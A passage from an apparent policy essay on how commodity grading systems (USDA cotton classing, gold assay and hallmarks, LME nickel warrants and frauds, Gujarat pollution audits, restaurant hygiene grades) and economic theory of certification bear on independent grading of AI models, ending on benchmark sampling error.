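2. USDA staff bring the sample to a moisture content of 6.75% to 8.25%, in a room at 70°F and 65% humidity. Damp cotton would test as stronger than it is.
3. The machine combs a tuft of fibres parallel and scans it with light. Length is the average for the longer half of the fibres. Length uniformity is the average for all the fibres divided by that figure, as a percentage.
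4. Two sets of jaws, an eighth of an inch apart, clamp the same tuft and pull until it breaks. The machine reports strength in grams per tex, the force needed to break a bundle of standard thickness.
5. The machine blows air through a fixed weight of cotton packed into a fixed volume. Fine fibres have more surface and let less air through. The reading, called micronaire, measures fineness and maturity together, and mills pay less for cotton that is either too fine or too coarse.
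6. The machine measures how much light the cotton reflects and how yellow it is, and converts the two numbers into a colour grade. A camera measures the specks on the surface, which determine the leaf grade.
7. A classer pulls the sample open in several places and looks for extraneous matter.

The machine grades colour by the old standard. A chart that USDA drew to match the boxes converts the machine's colour readings into grades, so the machine reproduces what the trade had already agreed to call middling.

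Different machines also have to give the same readings for the same cotton. The research bulletin Textile Topics points out that a mill can manage with a machine whose readings are consistently too high, because the mill learns what they mean. But people who trade cotton between distant places need readings that match. An AI company's in-house tests are like the mill's machine, good enough for comparing its own models but not for a public grade.

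To keep the machines accurate, USDA buys very uniform bales and turns them into calibration cotton. Cotton Incorporated says that seven laboratories, five of them USDA's, run at least 120 tests on each bale over two days. They test older reference cotton at the same time, so that the whole system doesn't drift from year to year. A calibrated machine must measure strength to within 0.5 grams per tex of the known value. Staff recheck the machines with known cotton every two hours, and once a week USDA has its offices test special samples and compares the results.

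The people who run the tests all work for USDA, unlike the grain inspectors of the 1970s. Classing is voluntary and owners pay a fee for it, but they need it to take part in the government's price support programme. USDA sells the leftover samples and puts the money towards its costs, whereas some of the grain inspectors had split the money from theirs among themselves. Sampling is a weaker point, because the gin and warehouse operators who act as sampling agents may have an interest in the result.

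### How often a second test agrees

Every day USDA picks about 1% of the samples at random and sends them overnight to Memphis for a second test. Earnest, a USDA official, describes the procedure in *Module Averaging*. The Memphis laboratory tests each sample on two machines and averages the readings. The original test counts as reproduced if it is within a set tolerance of that average. USDA's *Universal Classification Data Format* (2018) gives the results for 2011 to 2015:

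| Factor | Single test reproduced | Group average reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micronaire | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| Strength | 80.8% | 93.3% |
| Length | 79.5% | 91.4% |
| Length uniformity | 79.5% | 94.1% |

Even with controlled humidity, calibrated machines and government staff, a second test failed to reproduce about one length reading in five. USDA publishes these percentages without the width of the tolerance, so they don't show how large the disagreements were. A single reading can be noisy. In another set of slides, USDA allows the strength readings from the two sides of one sample to differ by 5 grams per tex, which is the difference between 25 ("intermediate") and 30 ("strong").

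The last column shows the results when USDA averages the readings for all the bales from one module, a large block of cotton that the farmer compresses in the field, and assigns the average to each bale. If the errors in individual tests are independent, averaging 16 tests cuts the typical error to a quarter. Agreement on micronaire hardly improved, so the disagreements probably came from something averaging doesn't remove, such as differences between machines or real differences between bales.

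Averaging is fair only if the bales in a module are alike. Earnest checked this using bales whose readings were far from their module's average. For bales from the middle of a module in 2006–07, the Memphis test reproduced the module's average strength 97.8% of the time but the bale's own original reading only 32.6% of the time, so most of these outlying readings were errors. Bales from either end of a module were more often truly different, at least in micronaire, and USDA lets them keep their own readings.

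Farmers and gins were slow to take up averaging, although it costs nothing extra. It covered about a quarter of the crop in 2007 and 67% in 2024, according to USDA's *Traditional Module Averaging* (2025). In 2024 the department also began a pilot in which groups of four bales share one set of quality data. USDA (2024) said that detailed data on every bale reassures buyers, but the trade also wanted to store and ship cotton more efficiently. A grade with too many numbers can make goods less fungible, because hardly any two units match. AI graders who report dozens of scores for each model could have the same problem.

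Cotton graders, human or mechanical, agree as well as they do because USDA and the trade keep paying for reference cotton, controlled rooms and constant retesting; competence alone has never been enough to make them agree. Two AI evaluators with the same written instructions shouldn't be expected to agree without similar work, and automated graders of AI answers do disagree.

### False packing and false origin

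The sample comes from the outside of the bale and makes up about a thousandth of its weight. A false-packed bale has good cotton on the outside and bad cotton, or something other than cotton, in the middle. The Cotton Futures Act banned such bales from delivery, but a sample from the sides may not reveal one. USDA's machines flag bales whose two sides differ sharply in colour, but this wouldn't catch a bale with two good sides. If a mill later finds the bad cotton, it can use the bale's number to identify the gin that packed it.

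Plastic causes a similar problem even when no one is dishonest. It isn't spread evenly through a bale, so a sample from a contaminated bale may contain none. Delhom and colleagues say that classers report even a single piece of plastic, whereas they ignore small amounts of most other extraneous matter. The owner can't remove the finding by having the sample classed again. The same rule would suit rare but serious failures in AI models. One confirmed failure would count against the model, however many tests it passed before or after.

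Even a perfect sample wouldn't show where the cotton grew. In August 2016 the American retailer Target dropped Welspun, a large Indian textile company, after finding that over about two years it had used other cotton in about 750,000 sheets and pillowcases labelled as Egyptian. Egyptian cotton is known for its long fibres, but other countries grow long-fibred cotton too, so machine measurements of fibre length and strength can't prove that cotton came from Egypt. American Pima is the same species, and until 1970 USDA's official name for it was American Egyptian.

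Proof of origin depends on records. In the American system, a bale's number and the gin's database can link the bale to a farm, a field and a seed variety, but the tag is no longer useful once a mill has spun the cotton. After that, a shopper has to trust the manufacturer. Someone who buys AI through an endpoint has a similar problem, since the answers could meet every limit of a grade and still come from a different model than the one on the invoice.

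## The historical record: metals

Gold and silver are easier to grade than corn or cotton because purity is almost the only quality that matters, and assayers have had an accurate test for it for centuries. But the test destroys the sample, and nobody wants to cut up a bar or a spoon every time it is sold. Metal traders have mostly avoided repeated testing by approving producers and keeping track of what they made.

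### Fire assay

Fineness is the amount of pure metal in parts per thousand, so gold of 995.8 fineness is 99.58% gold. An assayer measures it like this:

1. Weigh a small cutting, say 500 milligrams.
2. Wrap it in lead foil with some added silver and melt it in a porous cup. The lead and any cheap metals, such as copper, oxidise and soak into the cup, leaving a bead of gold and silver.
3. Flatten the bead and put it in nitric acid, which dissolves the silver. (Without the added silver, the acid couldn't reach the silver already locked inside the gold.)
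4. Weigh what is left. If it weighs 497.9 milligrams, the fineness is 497.9 / 500 = 995.8 parts per thousand.

A fire assay loses a trace of gold and leaves a trace of silver behind. In a "corrected" assay, the assayer therefore puts gold of known purity through the same furnace and adjusts the result, much as USDA checks its machines with calibration cotton. If a buyer and seller disagree, they can send another cutting to a third assayer and accept that assayer's result.

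### Hallmarks and the Trial of the Pyx

A shopper in medieval London couldn't test the purity of a silver cup, so it had to be tested before sale. A statute of 1300 gave this job to the wardens of the goldsmiths' craft, who struck a leopard's head on pieces that passed. From 1363 makers had to add their own mark. In 1478 the Goldsmiths' Company, the London guild, put a paid assayer in its hall (hence "hallmark") and introduced a letter that changed every year. If a marked piece was later found to be substandard, the letter showed which assayer had passed it.

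The marks therefore identified the maker and the grader, and they were on the metal itself, so they stayed with it. This also made them worth forging. Parliament made forging them a capital crime in the 1750s, and the maximum sentence under the Hallmarking Act 1973 is ten years in prison.

The royal mint stamped its own coins, so it needed an outside check. Since the thirteenth century, mint officials have set aside some new coins in a chest called a pyx, and a jury from outside the mint, nowadays goldsmiths, has counted, weighed and assayed them. Britain still holds this Trial of the Pyx every year. Even with an accurate test, people could argue about the standard. In 1710 the jury found that gold coins made under Isaac Newton, then Master of the Mint, were slightly below standard. Newton replied that the jury's reference plate, made in 1707, was too pure. Later juries went back to an older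 plate.

### The London Good Delivery list

The London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), the trade body for the wholesale gold and silver market, keeps a list of refiners whose bars its members will accept. Under LBMA's *Good Delivery List Rules* (2026), a gold bar must contain between 350 and 430 troy ounces of gold and have a fineness of at least 995.0 parts per thousand. It must also be marked with a serial number, the refiner's stamp, its fineness, and the month and year of manufacture. Buyers can't demand a particular brand unless the seller agrees.

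The bars are interchangeable even though they aren't identical, because traders count the gold in each one. A bar that weighs 401.125 ounces at 995.8 fineness counts as 399.440 ounces of gold. A refiner who casts bars at the 995.0 minimum gets credit only for the gold they contain, whereas a grain elevator gets the full No. 2 price for corn with 5% damage. Pricing by content removes most of the profit from mixing, but it works only when one measurement determines nearly all of a good's value.

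To get on the list, a refiner needs a net worth of at least £15 million and must refine at least 10 tonnes of gold a year. LBMA (2015) also required three years of production at that level before a refiner could join. LBMA wants its refiners to be able to deal with complaints about bad bars. Vault staff in London then examine the applicant's bars. According to Mining Weekly's *South Africa’s Rand Refinery is world-leading gold market referee, LBMA highlights*, the bars next go in two batches to referees, who melt and analyse them without learning the applicant's name. The referees are refiners with a record of very accurate assaying.

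For a long time, LBMA did not regularly retest refiners on the list. It announced a regular retest in April 2002, according to its *Refereeing the Good Delivery System*, and now conducts one every three years. An outside supervisor watches the refiner take a sample from a normal batch of molten gold just before casting. The refiner assays one piece, and two referees who don't know where the gold came from each assay another piece at least six times. The refiner passes if its result is within 0.15 parts per thousand of theirs, or about 0.06 ounces in a 400-ounce bar. If the gap is more than 0.25 parts per thousand, the refiner must provide new samples within a month. LBMA immediately suspends a refiner that fails two rounds in a row.

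This is a good test of a refiner's competence. It measures whether the refiner can tell how pure its own gold is, and therefore whether buyers can believe the purity marked on the bar. It is a weaker test of honesty, because the refiner knows the test is coming and pays the supervisor.

Buyers have to trust the fineness stamped on a bar, because nobody assays it again when it reaches a London vault. The vault's staff weigh the bar and inspect its surface. The weight they record overrides the refiner's, but they accept the stamped fineness. As long as the bar stays in the vaults, owners can trade it based on the records. Once it has left, a new buyer may want another assay, since no one can vouch for where it has been.

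### Approved brands and warehouse warrants

The London Metal Exchange (LME), the main exchange for industrial metals, uses a similar system. Nickel can be delivered on an LME contract only if it is an approved brand and at least 99.8% pure. A warehouse licensed by the exchange stores the metal and issues a document called a warrant. Each warrant gives its holder ownership of a particular parcel of about 6 tonnes of nickel. Traders who take delivery receive a warrant, and most never see the metal.

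A warrant names the parcel, so the warehouse isn't entitled to hand over worse metal of the same grade, as the Chicago elevators could with grain. *LME rocked by new nickel scandal after finding bags of stones* reports that traders had always considered metal on warrant perfectly safe.

### Stones in the nickel bags

On 17 March 2023 the London Metal Exchange told its members that it had cancelled nine nickel warrants. Its notice, *Invalidation of Nine Nickel Warrants and Asian Hours Nickel Trading Postponement* (2023), didn't name the warehouse or say what was in the bags. Reuters' *Nickel that failed LME standards was found in Access World warehouses* (2023) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the bags held stones and that JPMorgan owned the warrants. The warehouse was Access World's, in Rotterdam. The warrants covered 54 tonnes, or 0.14% of the nickel on warrant. Fastmarkets'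 *Access World and the non-nickel stones* puts the value at over $1.2 million and says the stones had been on warrant since the start of 2022, so they went unnoticed for about a year.

Most metals sit in open stacks, but much of the exchange's nickel comes as small briquettes in bags. According to *LME fights to regain trust after last year's nickel crisis* (2023), warehouses typically weighed the bags only once, on arrival. The exchange insisted that this weighing would have caught any bags of stones. If so, either somebody at the warehouse didn't weigh the bags properly or somebody swapped the nickel for stones later, but the exchange didn't say which.

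The fifth condition failed because the certificate no longer matched the goods. Nobody questioned the approved producer's nickel or how it was assayed.

Within a week, warehouses around the world had checked every bag of nickel on warrant and found no more irregularities. The London Metal Exchange then declared its intake procedures robust (*Completion of Nickel Warrant Checks and Confirmation of Asian Hours Nickel Trading*, 2023), but two months later it tightened its rules on handling and inspection. In April 2025 it fined Access World £60,000 for a different mistake. Burton reports in *LME fines warehouse that stored fake nickel for 2022 mishap* that staff had accidentally let 24 tons of nickel out of the warehouse in late 2022, and that the exchange didn't hear of it for about four months.

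Like Access World, the warehouse company PAC Global Services Spain kept loose records. The London Metal Exchange's *Disciplinary Action* (2026) describes the company's £250,000 penalty. In January 2023, inspectors found that its Rotterdam operation had deliberately sent three parcels of nickel to an unapproved site while the exchange's system still listed them in the warehouse. One bag of nickel had the wrong brand on its label. Two years later, the exchange found 62 parcels of the company's warranted copper in an open yard in Taiwan. The metal may have been good, but a buyer relying on the records would have been wrong about where it was or who had made it.

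### Trafigura's $500 million of nickel

The commodity trading company Trafigura lost far more on metal that had never been in the exchange's system. In 2022 it paid about $500 million for 107 cargoes of supposed LME-grade nickel from companies linked to the businessman Prateek Gupta. The High Court in London found that Gupta had defrauded Trafigura (*Trafigura v Gupta*, Saini 2026). The containers held stainless steel, iron briquettes and other cheap or worthless material. Trafigura resold nearly all of the 91 cargoes at the centre of the case for just under $10 million, about 2% of what it had paid.

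The trades were in effect loans. Trafigura bought containers at the start of a long voyage, using credit from Citibank, and Gupta's companies were supposed to buy them back at a higher price. Trafigura's security was the bill of lading, the shipping document that entitles its holder to collect the cargo. But the description on the bill was false, and Trafigura didn't open a container to check. In September 2020 its head of trade finance for refined metals pointed out in an email that the trade made little commercial sense for the other side. He added that "no one is really digging too much" because Trafigura held the original bills.

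Citibank asked for inspections in October 2022. Gupta's side agreed to have two cargoes inspected by a firm it chose, which the Indian authorities had already penalised for false certificates. Gupta's side objected when Trafigura insisted on using its own inspectors. Saini concluded that the sellers had planned to get a false report from a "friendly" inspector, which is the grade shopping that American grain law is meant to prevent. Trafigura opened its first containers on 9 November and found what looked like carbon steel.

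Gupta argued in his defence that two Trafigura traders had known all along that the cargoes might not be nickel. Saini rejected this, partly because the traders' private messages would have made no sense if they had known.

The third and fifth conditions had failed. No independent person had sampled the metal, and the document wasn't tied to what was in the container. Opening the container or assaying one cutting would have exposed the fraud. In several other trades, a second party produced its own bill of lading for the same cargo, so the document didn't guarantee that Trafigura was the only owner.

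The exchange had no warrants to cancel in this case. When it announced the problem with the stones, it urged owners of bagged nickel outside its system to make their own checks. In February 2026, a judge refused Gupta permission to appeal (Dourou, 2026, *Metals Magnate Denied Appeal In $500M Trafigura Fraud Case*). Atkins reported in August that Trafigura was still trying to recover its money (2026, *Gupta was convicted, then acquitted, in Dubai over Trafigura fraud*).

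### Real gold with forged marks

The forged gold bars were a stranger case, because the gold was real. *Fake-branded bars slip dirty gold into world markets* (Hobson, 2019) reports that over three years the industry had found at least 1,000 one-kilogram bars, worth at least $50 million, with forged logos of Swiss refineries. These were smaller than the bars in London's vaults. JPMorgan found the problem in 2017, when it noticed two bars with the same serial number. Refineries produce 2 to 2.5 million bars of this size a year, so the known forgeries were a tiny share, but the head of the refinery Valcambi thought many more were in circulation.

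One Swiss refinery tested three of the forgeries. Two were 99.98% pure and the third was 99.90%, slightly below the usual 99.99% for such bars but above the 99.5% minimum for a large London bar. The forgers were presumably trying to disguise where the gold came from, not to cheat buyers out of gold. A respected refiner's stamp suggests that the metal came from a lawful source, so a forged stamp lets people sell smuggled or illegally mined gold at full price. As with Egyptian cotton, no test of the material can establish that its source is the one claimed, and a certificate had again been attached to goods it didn't belong to.

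JPMorgan stopped buying gold in Asia unless it came fresh from a few refineries the bank trusted. ANZ said it already melted down and recast older bars before selling them. Refiners added security ink or scanned the fine texture of each bar's surface so that buyers could compare it with the refinery's records. LBMA began drawing up standards for such features and proposed a worldwide database of every kilobar. Its chief executive, Ruth Crowell, explained that forgers can copy any security feature on the bar itself. A buyer therefore needs a record that the forger can't change. Customers of an AI endpoint would likewise need a way to verify which model is running without relying on the provider's word.

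### When approving the producer is enough

Approving a producer is a sound substitute for testing every lot if the producer's process is stable, buyers can trace each lot back to the producer, and the producer would lose more from expulsion than it could gain by cheating.

Gold refining is a very stable process. Molten gold mixes well, so a small sample represents the whole batch, and next year's batch will be much like this year's. Even so, the LBMA lists each refinery at one location only and requires a month's notice before a refiner changes its process. AI developers change much more than that between models. A new model may behave differently from the last one even if the same people trained it by similar methods, so for grading it is closer to a new refinery than to a new batch. Audits of AI developers' practices can give buyers some confidence in how a firm works, but each new version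 would need its own tests.

Serial numbers make gold bars traceable, and a repeated number revealed the forgeries. The nickel cases show that an approved brand gives little assurance if nobody checks what is in the bag. For AI, a checksum can confirm the identity of a downloaded model, but not of a model served through an endpoint.

Gold refiners probably have strong reason to fear expulsion. A refiner that LBMA removes for serious compliance failures can't reapply for at least five years, and its new bars are no longer acceptable in London. Bars it made earlier usually keep their status, so LBMA can punish a refiner without hurting everyone who holds its gold. The exchange's fines on warehouse companies look mild by comparison, and they came years after the first breaches. But expulsion works only on producers the market can do without, which rules out the Chicago elevators and perhaps some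 AI developers.

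## Economic theory and experiments on graders

### How a single pass mark can rescue a market

Merchants were paying for graders long before economists explained why a market might need them. The standard explanation comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, American slang for a bad car, but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. Many owners of good cars keep their cars rather than accept that price.

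Suppose the quality of goods is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality of their own good and will accept any price at or above that number. Buyers value a good at 1.5 times its quality, so every sale could leave both sides better off, but buyers can't tell the goods apart.

Average quality is 50, so buyers start by offering 75. Sellers with goods better than 75 withdraw. The remaining goods average 37.5 and are worth 56.25 to buyers, who lower their offer, and more sellers leave. At any price p up to 100, the goods on offer have an average quality of p/2, and buyers value them at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is always less than the price. Nobody trades. On average each good would have been worth 25 more to a buyer than to its seller, and the market loses all of that. (Akerlof's own example is the same, except that quality runs from 0 to 2.)

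Suppose a grader whom everyone trusts marks every good of quality 50 or more. Marked goods average 75 and are worth 112.5 to buyers. Even the seller of a perfect good will take 100, so the whole upper half can sell at a price between 100 and 112.5. This recovers three-quarters of the lost gain. The lower half still doesn't sell, because buyers can't tell a good of quality 45 from one of quality 5.

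How much trade a pass mark allows depends on where it is set. With a pass mark of L, buyers will pay a price p only if p is no more than 3L, so a mark of 20 would keep everything above 60 off the market. All the goods in a class can sell if the best is at most three times as good as the worst. Three classes, starting at 33.3, 11.1 and 3.7, would recover over 99% of the gain from trade, almost as much as exact measurement would. The factor of three depends on how much more buyers value the goods than sellers do, and classes must be narrower when that difference is small.

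The AI market hasn't collapsed. Akerlof lists other institutions that reassure buyers, including guarantees, licences and brand names, and AI customers rely heavily on brands. A brand works because disappointed customers can buy less next time. This protects them fairly well on qualities they notice, but they may not notice a slightly worse model behind the same endpoint, or a dangerous failure that happens once in a million requests.

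The theory also requires the seller to know more than the buyer. If both are equally ignorant, Akerlof's market still works, at a price that reflects average quality. The theory fits substitution well, because a provider knows which model it is running. It fits rare safety failures less well, because the developer may not know about them either. A grader would then have to discover the failures, which is harder than certifying what the seller already knows.

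### What is cheap to measure

The grader in this example measures quality perfectly and for free. Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, examines what happens when measurement is expensive. A shopper who wants orange juice can cheaply weigh an orange, but the skin hides the pulp, so the weight is only a rough guide to the amount of juice. The grower knows more than the shopper and may profit from it. Barzel also mentions a shop that sold some sneakers for almost a third of the regular price because their size markings were missing. Finding the sizes again, and perhaps convincing customers that nothing else was wrong, apparently cost more than half the value of the shoes.

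Barzel expects sellers to do most of the sorting. A buyer who wants only the best quarter of the oranges in a bin has to inspect about four for each one they buy, and the next buyer inspects the rejects again. A seller needs to inspect each orange only once, and will sort just finely enough that buyers don't bother to pick through the bin.

A corn inspection covers one lot, but a test of one version of an AI model can serve all its customers, so even an expensive test may cost each of them very little. However, the test is only useful until the next update, so there is little time to recover its cost if the model changes often. Barzel also recognises that, as with cotton, sorting goods by every attribute may put each one in its own class.

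Letting the buyer find the defects is sometimes cheaper. Barzel argues that new cars come with warranties because the owner discovers faults by driving and the dealer can check the complaint at low cost. Used cars usually don't, because the dealer can't easily tell who caused the fault. AI is somewhere in between, because a provider may have a record of the failed request, but the customer's own instructions or software could have caused the failure.

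Barzel's later article, *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs* (2005), adds that guarantees enforced by the state need objective, verifiable measurements, while people in long-term relationships can rely on subjective ones. A contract could specify a violation rate on a fixed set of prompts, but probably not a customer's impression that a model has good judgement. That impression may still be a good reason to stay with the same developer.

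### Effort moves to the measured property

Sellers also change their behaviour once money depends on a measurement. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides their attention among several tasks. If the employer pays more for one task, the worker gives it more attention and the others less. The paper's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills tested. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils the answers.

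Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay even when the employer has a good, objective measure of one task. The harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for the worker's attention, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be.

If buyers pay more only for a higher score on a graded benchmark, an AI developer has a reason to work on that score instead of on how its model behaves in situations nobody tests. A precise capability grade beside a vague safety grade could therefore make models less safe than having no grades. The danger is smaller if the same work improves both capability and safety, because this argument assumes that the two compete for the developer's effort.

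When performance is hard to measure, employers can restrict what workers do instead of rewarding results, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. For AI, buyers or regulators could require certain safety practices, such as reporting serious incidents, without trying to grade the outcome precisely. A developer could also choose not to tie its safety staff's pay to benchmark scores.

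### Certifiers who say little and sellers who shop around

Graders have their own interests, which can affect how much they reveal. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) finds that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. Such a certifier can also keep a large share of the gains from trade.

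A simple case shows why. Quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100, but sellers have no use for the goods, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If the certifier publishes exact scores, weaker sellers won't pay for one. Its most profitable fee is 25. The better half of sellers pay it, the other half sell unscored goods for 25 each, and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller. If the certifier gives the same certificate to everything above zero, buyers pay 50 for certified goods and nothing for the rest, which they assume are worthless. The certifier can then charge every seller almost 50, even though buyers learn very little about quality from the certificate.

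A private firm with a monopoly on AI grading might likewise prefer a low pass mark that nearly everyone meets. A public or charitable grader wouldn't have the same reason to maximise its fees. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* gives slightly more reason for optimism about private graders. It models a seller who, like an AI developer, can choose how good a product to make, and finds that a certifier leads to better quality, though still not as good as if buyers had full information.

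A certifier may issue broad grades for reasons other than self-interest. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels. Energy Star is voluntary and shows only that a product met a standard, while EnergyGuide, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives exact energy use and expected cost. A voluntary scheme has to attract sellers, and a seller with a mediocre product may accept a pass but refuse to have its score published. But certifiers that issue pass/fail labels often keep the test results confidential, so outsiders can't look for suspicious clusters near the limit the way GAO did with the barge certificates.

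Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp argue that competition can also make ratings less accurate. Their theory concerns credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. In their model, each rating agency gives an honest estimate that is right on average, but the seller of the asset collects several ratings and publishes only the best one.

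Suppose each rater's typical error is 1 point, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Publishing the better of two ratings overstates quality by 0.56 points on average, and publishing the best of five overstates it by 1.16. If the typical error is 10 points, these figures become 5.6 and 11.6. Sellers of simple assets therefore gain little from shopping for ratings, because the raters nearly agree. Issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, but ratings inflation had only recently become a problem when Skreta and Veldkamp wrote in 2009. They argue that it emerged because assets had become more complex.

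AI models are complex too, and graders who use different questions or settings can honestly reach different results. Having only a few graders limits shopping between firms, but a developer could still commission several tests from one grader and publish only the best result. A regulator could make developers register each outside evaluation before it starts and publish every result. That would keep the benefits of competition, unlike relying on a single agency, as American grain law mostly does. Skreta and Veldkamp also consider having investors commission the ratings, which reduces the bias but could destroy the market for information, because anyone who can learn a rating from someone else has little reason to buy it.

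### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on graders comes from a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

A 1996 court order required certain highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons of every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, an auditor could stay with a plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking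 all the readings.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not where or when.
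4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000.

The other plants stayed on the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of those plants, without telling the auditors that this was possible.

| | Old system | New system |
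| --- | --- | --- |
| False "pass" readings, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' dust and soot readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust and soot readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust and soot, but the colleges' back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors must have been inventing numbers, because their readings clustered just below the limit and the colleges' didn't. If plants had been cleaning their smoke only as much as the law required, both sets of readings would have clustered there. Auditors sometimes invented readings even for very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

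In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. The new system therefore did more than attract more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than plants in the old one about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

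The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave other offenders. The size of the average effect is also somewhat uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system influence it. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues have good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

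The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

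Gujarat nevertheless adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by a funder of the trial, the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had not started on-site back-checks by 2019. Officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggests that the cause may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the system Gujarat adopted works.

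The main lesson is that auditors report differently depending on who chooses, pays and checks them. This should apply wherever AI developers hire their own evaluators, and it may matter even more because there are so few developers. A grader with five equal clients risks losing a fifth of its income if it fails one of them. Paying graders from a common fund would remove that risk.

Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI, which may have only a handful of developers and qualified graders, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms. Learning how to test a complicated model also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when clients are expensive to get to know. They think auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but add that reputation alone hasn't kept reporting reliable in the United States.

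Back-checks could be more thorough for AI than for factories, because there are few models to grade and a second team could repeat the important tests on every one instead of a 20% sample. The second team would need to test the same version with the same settings. If a provider updated the model between the two tests, nobody could tell whether a different result came from a careless grader or from the update.

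### Restaurant grades

The pollution reports went to a regulator, but a commodity grade is for buyers. Restaurant hygiene cards are a closer comparison, because customers can see the grade before deciding where to eat. Los Angeles County introduced the cards in 1998, and in 2003 Jin and Leslie reported that they had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) found that this result did not hold up under improved data and methods.

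They were replying to a paper with the same title by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), who went back to the hospital data and added more. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state before the cards appeared, and illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues found the same supposed effect in southern counties that hadn't changed how they graded restaurants.

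Jin and Leslie replied that admissions in Los Angeles clearly fell compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. The outbreak was in the south, so the southern comparison is more convincing, and it leaves little evidence for the 20% figure. The cards may still have prevented some illness. A small number of outbreaks caused most of the hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that more careful methods couldn't reliably detect even a large effect.

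The 2003 study found that hygiene scores had no effect on a restaurant's revenue until the cards showed customers the grades. After that, an A seemed to increase revenue. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%, but this could be because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more generous.

*Fudging the nudge*, Ho's study of restaurant grading in several places, found uniform grade inflation in San Diego. An A is of little use to a diner if nearly every restaurant has one. In New York, Ho found that the grades were too noisy. A grader can correct inflation by setting stricter cutoffs, but that won't help if a restaurant's grade depends largely on which day the inspector came. AI grades could have both problems, because models improve quickly enough for many to reach the top grade, and scores can vary between tests.

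How a grade is displayed also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. When the researchers added an alert that appeared only for the worst restaurants, intentions fell by another 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to get a second one. A prominent warning about an AI model's serious failure might likewise influence buyers more than another number in a long report.

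Proving that AI grades prevent harm would be even harder than proving that restaurant grades do. Serious accidents are likely to be rare and may come in clusters, like outbreaks of food poisoning, and a few developers sell the same models almost everywhere. If they all adopted a grade at once, researchers would have no ungraded group to compare them with. Many more firms build products on these models, so a regulator could introduce grades for those products in random order and compare the early group with the late one.

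## Repeated measurement of models: capability and reliability

An unchanged AI model can score differently when it takes the same test twice. If its scores vary a lot, two honest graders will often put it in different classes. The classes can be narrow when scores barely vary, but a buyer still needs to know whether a high score means the model will do good work on the buyer's own tasks.

### Sampling error

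Suppose a model gets 70% of a benchmark's 500 questions right. If the questions are a random sample of all questions of that kind, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The grader can be 95% confident that the true score is between 66% and 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

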